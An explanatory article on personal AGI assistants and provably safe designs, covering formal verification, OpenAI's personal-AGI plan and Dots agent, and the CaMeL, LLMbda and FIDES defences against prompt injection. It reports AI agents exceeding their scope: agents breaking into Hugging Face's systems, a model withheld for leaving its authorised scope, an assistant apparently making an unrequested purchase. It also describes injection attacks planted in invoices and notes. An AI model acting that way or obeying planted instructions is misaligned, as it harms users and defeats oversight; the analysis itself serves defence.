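# Personal AGI systems built on provably safe architectures

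## What a personal AGI with proved safety would be

A personal AGI is a general-purpose AI system that acts for one person and has access to that person's data, accounts and tools. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people do, but the term is used loosely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said much the same, but neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). For safety, the exact threshold matters less than the fact that the system takes on whatever task its owner gives it and can carry it out itself, for example by sending an email or moving money.

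A personal AGI with a provably safe architecture would come with a proof that a mathematical model of the system meets a specification, given stated assumptions. A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. Under this deployment model, every person would have their own general-purpose system, and proof, not testing alone, would limit what it can do. Either feature could exist without the other, since a company could sell a billion assistants without safety proofs, and a government could run one proved system for a whole country.

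### Who makes which claim

The two claims mostly come from different people. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists a personal AGI for everyone on Earth among OpenAI's three main goals, but offers no proofs. *Guardian Angels*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, proposes using learning methods to make language models imitate each user's values and preferences. Some people already pay for an early version. Semafor's *The man who is paying to see the future* describes Bill Nguyen, an entrepreneur whose assistant asked for his calendars, call logs and location history and has permission to email people on his behalf.

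Work on provably safe AI has focused on uses other than personal AGI. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want society to run powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof the receiver checks before running it. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run AI. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), seeks guarantees for AI-written code and control systems in critical domains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions general-purpose assistants, but warns that they may need specifications with broad definitions of harm, whereas a narrow service can often use a definition fitted to its task.

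Tegmark and Omohundro come close to joining the claims in one sentence, where they write that a person or organisation that wants to be sure "their AGI" never lies or escapes must impose that requirement and run only versions that provably obey it. They do not explain how a private person would write the requirement or obtain the proof.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Programme Thesis* (2026) comes closest to proposing a personal AGI with proved safety. It describes a world in which AI agents are people's "faithful representatives", each holding its owner's private information and negotiating directly with other agents, with privacy secured by the system's architecture rather than a platform's promise. Its criteria for success include formal guarantees, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page lists nearly £50m in funding. But the thesis sets out aims and has no results yet. ARIA divides the problem into alignment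 (the agent's match with its owner's preferences), intelligence and coordination, and funds only coordination, because it thinks progress there is possible even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. Within coordination, it expects to concentrate on negotiation and the design of security protocols. It gives less priority to the component that would turn one person's loosely stated wishes into a formal policy, which may be the hardest part of a personal AGI.

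### A small program and one proof

A program of three lines is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It keeps a balance in whole pence, which starts at zero or more, and makes payments from it:

```
pay(amount):
    if amount ≤ balance:
        balance := balance − amount
```

The specification in this example is that the balance never falls below zero. The proof assumes a balance b ≥ 0 before a call. If the amount a is greater than b, the program does nothing and the balance is still b. If a ≤ b, the new balance is b − a, which is at least zero. Since the balance starts at or above zero and no call can take it below, the specification holds after any number of calls, whatever amounts anyone enters.

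A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a proof, so that nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof system that has 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They would therefore let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, provided that it does not write the checker.

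The proof above is correct, but the program is still bad. Calling it with an amount of −50,000 adds £500 that nobody deposited, and the balance stays above zero, as specified. In *Guardians of the Agents*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer gives an example closer to what AI assistants do. A user asks an AI to delete two text files, and its plan deletes every text file in the folder. The plan meets a specification that requires only that the two files be gone afterwards. It fails verification if the specification also requires all other files to stay as they were, a clause that logicians call a frame condition. People leave such clauses out because a human helper wouldn't need to be told.

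There is a second fault, of another kind. The proof treats numbers as mathematicians do, without an upper limit, while many programs store an integer in 32 binary digits, which hold nothing above 2,147,483,647. With £1,000 in the account and an amount of −2,147,483,000 pence, the subtraction overflows and the stored balance comes out at about minus £21 million. The property that the proof established for ideal numbers is false on the machine. (Changing the test to 0 < amount ≤ balance cures both faults, since the new balance then always lies between zero and the old one.)

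A guarantee's trusted base is the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold. Here it includes the proof checker, the chip's arithmetic, and the compiler that translates the three lines into machine instructions. Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides, lists the hardware, machine language, operating system and operating environment as needing a formal model, and adds that proofs are "only as good as the accuracy of the model".

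The program's balance can also be wrong even when its arithmetic is right, because a direct debit can leave the bank account between two calls. A proof about the real account needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the system's surroundings. Here, the model must include who else can withdraw money, when, and how much. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to discount a guarantee for doubts about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the property holds in reality. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound drops to about 37% after a thousand steps, which is a weak guarantee for an assistant that acts all day.

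### Proof against testing

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and observing the results. The three-line program with 32-bit numbers has about 9 × 10¹⁸ combinations of balance and amount, and trying them all at a billion per second would take roughly 290 years. The proof covers them all in two cases. A language model accepts inputs thousands of words long, so testing an AI assistant on every possible input is infeasible.

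Testers therefore check a sample of cases. If an assistant handles 10,000 independent test invoices without a mistake, standard statistics give 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That holds only if real invoices resemble the test invoices, and fraudsters try to make sure theirs do not. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release and that users got round its safety measures within a day. They also cite work on backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a model during training, which can be cryptographically hard to find for anyone who does not know the trigger. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit, says that tests are crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that an important class of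 failures is absent.

Tegmark and Omohundro cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may find. This is right in principle but matters less in practice than they suggest, because the proof that a system is safe could be as long as a list of every state the machine can be in. A system can be safe even if nobody is able to find or check the proof, so the lack of a known proof is not evidence of a flaw.

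Proof can also miss faults, because it covers only what somebody thought to specify, as the negative payment showed. A tester who happened to type a minus sign would have caught that fault immediately. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a safety case may draw on empirical evidence as well as theory, and the arguments for proof give no reason to stop testing.

### An invoice in the inbox

Suppose a user has asked her personal AGI to deal with bills that arrive by email. A builder's invoice for £420 comes in. The AGI opens it, reads the payee, account number and amount, and instructs the bank to pay from her account. At least four things could go wrong.

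A criminal may have forged the invoice by copying the builder's letterhead and changing the account number. The message may also contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an AI reads that the AI treats as an instruction. For example, a line in white type could tell the assistant to treat the sender as already approved.

The assistant could leak its user's data. Meijer describes a mail assistant with two harmless-looking tools, one that fetches messages and one that sends them. An incoming email claims that compliance rules require an external backup of the mailbox, and the assistant sends the attacker a summary of the user's private correspondence without telling her. A personal AGI would hold much more than mail. *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier on Security, 2025) calls for a personal data store that the user can audit and control in detail, because many different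 AI models could use it.

The assistant could misread her wishes. Perhaps the builder never finished the job and she meant to withhold payment, but said so only on the telephone. In a case that involved no attacker, Nguyen, the entrepreneur in Semafor's article, received a high-end desktop computer he had not ordered and concluded that his assistant had bought it.

Finally, the payment could harm a third party. The account may be joint, and the £420 may be the other holder's share of the rent. Or the invoice may be for spyware that the user wants to put on someone else's phone. In the spyware case, the assistant is doing exactly what the user asked, and making it more obedient would make matters worse.

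### Four things a proof can cover

An assistant consists of a learned model, which takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software that fetches mail, keeps passwords and contacts the bank. Engineers can prove statements about the ordinary software without assuming anything about the model's output. They might prove that the software sends money only to accounts the user has approved, and never more than £1,000 in a month. That guarantee would hold even if an attacker controlled every word the model produced. It would prevent a payment to a forged account number, but it wouldn't prevent the assistant from paying an approved builder who bills twice, as long as the payments stayed within the monthly limit.

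Proving something about the learned model itself is a different task. The model is a neural network, a very large arithmetic formula whose numbers come from training, not from a programmer. One might try to prove that the network reads the same amount from a given invoice however it is laid out. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that this will work for language models, because they consider the models' inner workings too messy to verify easily. They would rather extract what the network has learned, rewrite it as conventional code and prove properties of that code. They concede that this idea is controversial.

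Another approach leaves the model unproved and requires a proof for each action it proposes. In Meijer's scheme, the assistant writes its whole plan before acting, and a verifier checks the plan against a policy, such as one that forbids sending mailbox contents to an outside address. The plan runs only after it passes, so instructions hidden in an invoice that the assistant reads along the way cannot change it. More ambitious versions add a world model that predicts the consequences of each action, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the world allows only actions whose predicted consequences meet the specification. In both cases, the check is only as good as the policy. A rule about mailbox contents, for example, would not stop the assistant from paying a bill the user disputes.

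That leaves the system's aim of serving its user. The statement to prove would be something like "the assistant pays only when she would want it to", which first requires a mathematical definition of "want". Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone must extract its beliefs from a black box. People also disagree about the edge cases of harm. Proofs about aims do exist for simplified mathematical users, but the main question is how well they apply to an actual person. Even a perfect proof of this kind would not protect the owner of the phone.

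### The questions to ask of any guarantee

"Provably safe" can describe any of these achievements, which differ enormously in what a user gains from them. Four questions bring out the differences.

1. What has someone proved? The exact statement matters, and so does its strength. Dalrymple and colleagues count as guarantees not only proofs that a system always meets its specification but also upper bounds on the probability of a violation, and even estimates of such a bound that become exact only as computing time grows.
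2. About which mathematical model? A theorem about ideal integers, a simulated bank or a perfectly rational user carries over to the real thing only so far as the model resembles it.
3. On which assumptions? These include everything in the trusted base, and often something about people, for instance that the user read the account number before she approved it.
4. At what cost? Specialists' labour and computing time are the obvious items. A less obvious one is the set of useful tasks an assistant can no longer do because no proof is available for them. Meijer expects that planning in advance helps a model reason, but acknowledges that nobody had formally measured the effect on its usefulness.

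A personal AGI with proved safety could also demand too much of the user's attention. An assistant that asks her to confirm every payment to a new account is easy to specify and fairly easy to verify. But Meijer notes that when software asks for consent at every step, people tire of the questions and click "Allow" without reading. A proof that no payment leaves without her approval is then still valid, but it protects her very little.

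## OpenAI's plan to give everyone a personal AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the most prominent promise of a personal AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the plan on 8 June 2026. OpenAI's website carries it as "Built for broad benefit", while NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* gives the title as "Built to benefit everyone". Altman and Pachocki list three goals:

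- Build an automated AI researcher. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, working with its human researchers.
- Accelerate science and economic growth, and share the gains widely.
- "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", for people to use in whatever way they choose.

The third goal predates the plan. In February 2025, Altman published an essay about making AGI useful to everyone on Earth. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) highlights his "strange-sounding" idea of giving each person a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power.

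Altman and Pachocki compare AI with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. People who had hauled water by hand and kept food on ice got pumps, refrigerators and radios, and the larger gains came from what people did once many of them had power. The comparison is a fair argument for wide access, though they admit that electricity's benefits arrived unevenly. It works less well for control. A company that runs an AI model for its customers can restrict what they use it for and change how it behaves overnight, whereas an electricity company doesn't decide which appliances a household may plug in and can't change what a refrigerator does.

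The plan contains no technical design. A personal AGI could be one model in a company's data centre with a separate memory for each user, or a program on hardware the user owns. The choice affects who can read the user's data and who can switch the system off, but Altman and Pachocki don't say which they have in mind. They also give no price, and the only date in the plan is for the automated researcher.

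They write that powerful systems must stay aligned with human intent and under human control, but they state this as an aim, without a specification or formal guarantee. They also think OpenAI will need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment, so the safety of the personal AGI depends partly on whether the automated researcher succeeds.

### What a personal agent can reach in 2026

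OpenAI's closest product so far is Dots, a personal agent launched on 29 September 2026. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, leaves it to users to decide whether Astra counts as AGI. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman told the launch audience people could delegate work to Dots as they would to a capable engineer or a chief of staff.

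Each agent works on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud that has a browser and stays separate from the user's device unless she connects the two. At launch, Dots could use over 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. By December it could use more than 10,000 plugins, including Gmail, Google Drive and the grocery service Instacart, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Dots also learns the user's preferences from her past ChatGPT conversations. In the United States, it can buy things with the user's approval through a feature called Wallet, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*.

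One of OpenAI's own examples resembles the builder's invoice, except that here the user is owed the money. An early tester had forgotten to bill a publication for some work. Dots detected this, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent*.

OpenAI has built in several limits, but each protects less than it may seem to. Dots signs in to websites with saved passwords that the model never sees, so the model can't be tricked into revealing them. It can still do harm inside an account once it has signed in.

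When Dots has no assigned task, it does "proactive research" in the user's connected apps. In this mode it has read-only access and can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser, so a prompt injection it encounters can't immediately trigger a payment. But The Indian Express also reports that Dots carries context from one channel to another, so an instruction it reads during this research might influence a later task, when it has permission to act.

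Users can also watch a task in progress and stop it, which helps only if they are watching. iAfrica adds that Dots will soon get its own email addresses. Unless OpenAI restricts who can write to them, strangers will then be able to send the agent text without going through the user's inbox.

The password rule and the read-only rule concern ordinary software around the model, which is the part of an assistant where proofs are most feasible. OpenAI has presented both as product features. Users who rely on them are trusting OpenAI's engineering and its description of that engineering.

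Dots is also far from universal. OpenAI first offered it to people on its expensive Pro plan and to some business customers, and Altman told Ortiz that the feature needs a lot of computing power. On 2 December, OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge and said more efficient models had made this possible. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers. Even if every subscriber had Dots, only a little over 1% of the world's population would have it. OpenAI has not said when people in most African countries, for example, will get it.

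Its main rival is Meta's Muse. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded the app about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks.

### The argument from distributed power

Altman and Pachocki defend personal AGI as a useful product and also argue that it makes the world safer. They write that concentrated power has made societies fragile, while widely shared power has made them more resilient. If many people hold advanced AI, more of them can help build what the plan calls AI resilience, meaning the organisations and systems through which a society withstands disruption. Their example is the car, which became broadly beneficial after societies added seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests. Altman (2026) presents the choice more starkly in *Our principles*, as one between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralised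 way.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made a similar case in a July 2025 letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence to pursue their own aims, whereas he said other companies wanted to use the technology centrally to automate all valuable work. He expected people to use it through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does, which would give the assistant even more private data than a mailbox does. Zuckerberg's argument rests mostly on individual freedom, while OpenAI adds the claim about society's resilience and lists automated research as a goal alongside personal AGI. He acknowledged new safety risks and said Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly but, like OpenAI, he offered no formal guarantee.

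The weak step in both arguments is the inference that people who have access to an assistant also have power. A person who uses an assistant in a company's data centre gains new abilities, but the company can withdraw them. If a billion people come to depend on the same company's assistant, more people have these abilities, but the company has also become more powerful.

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving only his own views, offers a good reason to take this seriously. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Autonomous weapons and income from data centres could end that dependence, and citizens might then keep the vote but lose their bargaining power. If he is right, the value of a personal AGI depends on whether it gives its owner bargaining power.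 An assistant that a government or company can switch off would be of little use in a dispute with that government or company.

Ball wants a balance in which no small group can dominate, rather than as much power as possible for everyone. He thinks this balance would fail if any malicious individual could easily harm millions, just as it would if people lacked control over their own tools. Decentralisation also doesn't by itself stop AI systems from exceeding their instructions. Ball cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman also separates these risks in a post of 14 September, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises. He named two ways for AI to go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in one person or company. Giving everyone a personal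 AGI would at best address the second danger.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as state of the art in several fields, including cybersecurity, and reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. But the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities.

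The release order followed the same logic. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* says the model went first to customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, then to other selected customers before the general public. By December, OpenAI and Amazon were offering companies a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find and fix weaknesses in their software, with up to $25 million in credits for eligible customers, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

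There is a strong case for these limits. Someone who could break into thousands of computers at once would hold the kind of power that Ball thinks no individual should have, and it makes sense to let defenders repair their software first. But the limits are incompatible with the simple version of the distribution argument, in which spreading AI's capabilities makes everyone safer. They fit only a weaker version, in which most capabilities should be widely available and somebody has to decide on the exceptions. OpenAI made that decision for Astra's cyber tools. As a result, a large company can get help with attacks on its systems, but a private person, who may want to test her own home network, cannot get that help from her assistant.

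OpenAI also reportedly shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report on 28 September, the day before Dots launched, under the headline *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Staying within scope is among the most basic requirements for a personal AGI. For example, an assistant with permission to read an invoice must not treat that as permission to pay it.

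The decision counts in favour of central control. OpenAI found a fault in testing and withheld the model from the public, which it could not have done if people had already been running copies on their own machines. The decision also shows how much users depend on the developer's tests when the surrounding software places no proven limit on the model.

### Who decides what the assistant may do

Critics of the plan have focused on this dependence. *OpenAI发布个人AGI愿景* (2026), a post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, observes that OpenAI calls personal AGI a system for everyone but still decides how it operates, what safeguards it has and when new capabilities arrive.

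When Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI should put more effort into personal AGI, many of the replies were about GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had already withdrawn. People said they had relied on it for emotional support and creative work. Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'* quotes one complaint: "You already built it. It was called GPT-4o. You took it away." OpenAI may have had good reasons to withdraw the model, but users had no say in the decision.

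OpenAI says the public should set the limits and users should be free within them. As early as 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted democratic decisions about the bounds on powerful AI and "a lot of control" for users inside those bounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In April 2026 Altman repeated that key decisions should not be "just made by AI labs", and the June plan lists public oversight and open ecosystems among the things that matter. None of these statements describes a body that could overrule OpenAI on what a personal AGI may do, or a way for a user to appeal. Altman also leaves the company some discretion, since he can imagine periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

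Part of OpenAI's proposed open ecosystem already exists. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes how outside developers can launch their own products to ChatGPT's users. This gives people more to choose from, but the products still reach them through OpenAI's app. Competition from other companies is a better check on OpenAI, because a dissatisfied user can leave for Muse or another agent. Leaving becomes harder, though, as an assistant learns more about its user. The separate, user-controlled data store that Schneier on Security proposed would help, since a new assistant could start from the same records.

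OpenAI's most detailed proposal on oversight is *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea to an essay Pachocki published eight days earlier. The standards would apply across the industry so that cautious companies do not lose out. OpenAI says it lost out in this way when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.

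OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests. Perplexity may be a reasonable measure of general ability, but it doesn't measure whether an assistant will respect its user's permissions. The criteria for the first threshold are more relevant to that question because they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

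Shared standards of this kind would give outsiders some influence over how capable anyone's assistant may become, but each company would still write the everyday rules about mail, files and payments. A formal guarantee wouldn't change that. It could let users confirm that the software enforces the rules the company has announced, if they could also verify that the company was running the same software it had proved to be compliant.

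## CaMeL, an assistant with proved limits on where data can flow

Researchers have already built assistants in which ordinary software, outside the AI model, enforces rules about mail, files and payments. The best-known design is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It limits which actions an assistant can take and where the user's data can go, without assuming the model resists manipulation.

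### Why an assistant that reads mail is at risk

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the body of an email as one sequence of text. It has no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*. Anyone who knows the user's email address can therefore send instructions to her assistant without breaking into any account. Attackers can also put instructions in web pages, calendar invitations and shared documents. If a prompt injection works, the attacker can use whatever permissions the user has given the assistant.

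In 2024 tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, more capable models tended to be easier to attack with prompt injection, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a second model to detect injections cut the success rate to 8%.

The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks detection is the wrong approach. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that 99% is a failing grade in security because attackers look for the remaining 1%. If a detector stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

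### A request becomes a program

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output and refers to it by a variable name.

CaMeL's designers found a gap in this scheme. Suppose the user asks her assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can't give the privileged model new instructions, but can replace Bob's address with another. The assistant then carries out the steps it planned, but sends the document to a stranger.

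CaMeL closes the gap by keeping track of where each value came from. If the user says "pay the invoice the builder emailed today", it works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns her request into a program in a restricted version of the Python language, before anyone has opened the email.
2. When the program calls for it, the quarantined model reads the email and fills in the fields the program asks for, here an account number and an amount.
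3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="builder", date="today")
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
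send_money(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

This kind of tracking is called information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives simple rules for combining labels. If an assistant derives a value from two others, only people who may read both may read the result, so its set of readers is the intersection of theirs. Its set of sources is the union of theirs, because anyone who could influence either value could influence the result. The assistant can send a message only if every recipient is in the message's set of readers.

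For example, only the user may read her bank statement, while she and the builder may both read his invoice. A summary of the two documents has the reader set {user} ∩ {user, builder} = {user}, so the assistant can't email it to the builder, whatever instructions his invoice contains.

The design also helps with privacy. The privileged model has to be good at planning and will probably run in a company's data centre, but it needs only the user's request. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be smaller and could run on the user's machine, so the company would never receive the user's mail.

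### What CaMeL does with the builder's invoice

If the line of white type contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, CaMeL won't forward it, because the program has no step that forwards mail and the quarantined model has no tools. At worst, the line can make the quarantined model fill in the wrong account or amount.

A forged account number gets further. The interpreter labels it as coming from the email, and a sensible policy lets `send_money` use only accounts that the user has supplied or approved, so the interpreter would stop the payment or ask her about it. It would do the same with an honest builder's first invoice, because that account number also arrives by email and carries the same label.

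The amount is harder to protect. Once the user has approved the builder's account, the program can take the account number from her list of payees and only the amount from the email. If the invoice lists £4,200 for a job that cost £420, the assistant pays £4,200. The policy can't require the amount to come from a trusted source, because the sender of a bill always sets the amount. CaMeL also can't detect that the builder never finished the job, a problem that falls under learning the user's wishes.

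Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a similar limit in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They present six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger harmful actions, and use CaMeL as their example of one, "code-then-execute". In another of the six, an assistant that collects the month's invoices for an accounting department gives each file to a separate model that can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can be counted as an invoice, but it can't make the assistant fetch other files. They note that the attacker could do the same by sending a fake invoice.

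In the strictest pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. This makes injections in outside data harmless, but such an assistant couldn't read an invoice.

### How much of this is proved

CaMeL is meant to guarantee that nothing the assistant reads can add a step to the program, and that no value reaches a tool whose policy forbids that value's labels. This assumes that the labels on incoming data are correct, that the user hasn't pasted an attacker's text into her request, and that the interpreter and operating system work correctly.

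CaMeL also depends heavily on the policy. If the policy trusts every account number that arrives from the builder's address, a criminal who takes over the builder's mailbox can redirect the payment without violating the policy. CaMeL's designers list the need to write and update these rules as a limitation, along with the approval fatigue that Meijer warned of, and say that prompt injection is not "fully solved". A tired user may still approve the forged invoice. Willison recalls that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

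The designers describe CaMeL's security as provable, but they haven't published a theorem that covers the whole system. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) make this point in *The LLMbda Calculus*, noting that the designers themselves call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. They also found leaks:

- A program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. Suppose it changes a public variable only when the user's balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable keeps both its old value and its public label, but that value now shows that the balance is high.
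- CaMeL reruns a failed program from outside the interpreter that tracks the labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can give it away one bit at a time.
- Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of fixed text makes the result count as trusted.

An outsider would struggle to exploit the first of these, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the outsider's text. The reruns are more worrying because they depend on error messages from earlier attempts, which CaMeL censors but without a formal guarantee.

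Garby and colleagues offer LLMbda, a replacement that does have a theorem. It is a small programming language for AI agents, and they checked its security proofs in the proof system Lean. Suppose two runs differ only in the user's secrets, and let μ₀ and μ₁ be their respective probabilities for each outcome that an outsider could see. By the theorem, some single distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both μ₀ and μ₁ for every outcome.

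ω describes an imagined run of the program with a blank in place of every computation that touches a secret. The result can't depend on the secrets, and this version finishes at least as often as the original. If both original runs always finish, μ₀ and μ₁ each add up to 1, so they must both equal ω and the outsider learns nothing. If a run sometimes fails to finish, that failure can still reveal something about the secrets.

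The theorem covers every program a model might write in the language, which is a big advance on CaMeL. But it treats the tools and data sources as part of the program, while real ones, such as a bank, are outside it.

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, has a weaker theorem. The theorem rules out copying secrets directly to places where outsiders can see them, but it doesn't cover what someone could infer from the order in which the assistant uses its tools. Costa and colleagues chose this limit deliberately, because a stronger rule would essentially forbid the assistant from using any tool with publicly visible effects after one that may have read something private.

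### The cost in usefulness

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying the bill in a named text file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code, rather than another AI model, checks the outcome, so an injection can't manipulate the evaluation.

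CaMeL's designers report that it solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. According to Garby and colleagues, two injections counted as successes in the designers' tests. In one, the user had told the assistant to pay whatever a document said, which the designers consider outside CaMeL's scope. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly scored this as following the injection.

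Other researchers have published much lower figures for usefulness. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) cite published results for CaMeL with GPT-4o, which they could not fully reproduce. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival system and runs CaMeL's code through an adapter. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks.

| Source of the figures | Tasks solved by CaMeL, no attack | Comparison |
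|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's designers | 77% | 84%, undefended |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0%, undefended |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 60.8%, SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 37.5% | 66.7–70.8%, CaMeL without its policies |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models, the policies and the connecting software differ. The banking test best shows the effect of the policies, since it compares the same assistant with and without them. Turning the policies on roughly halved the number of tasks it solved. GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 each succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts with the policies on, which suggests that the policies limited CaMeL more than the models' ability did.

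CaMeL also needs more computing than an ordinary agent. Its designers report that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

The policies appear to add little security given this drawback. In the banking reruns, across both models tested, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 succeeded with them. CaMeL's separation of its two models had already stopped most attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call.

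But AgentDojo probably understates the value of the policies. Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticise its attacks as weak and show that a much simpler defence also reduces successful attacks to zero. This defence asks a language model to remove suspicious text from whatever a tool returns, and an assistant using it with GPT-4o still solves 74% of the tasks. The filter offers no guarantee, and a cleverer attacker may get text past it. A perfect score on AgentDojo therefore can't distinguish a system with a guarantee from a good filter, so the case for CaMeL has to rest mainly on how it works.

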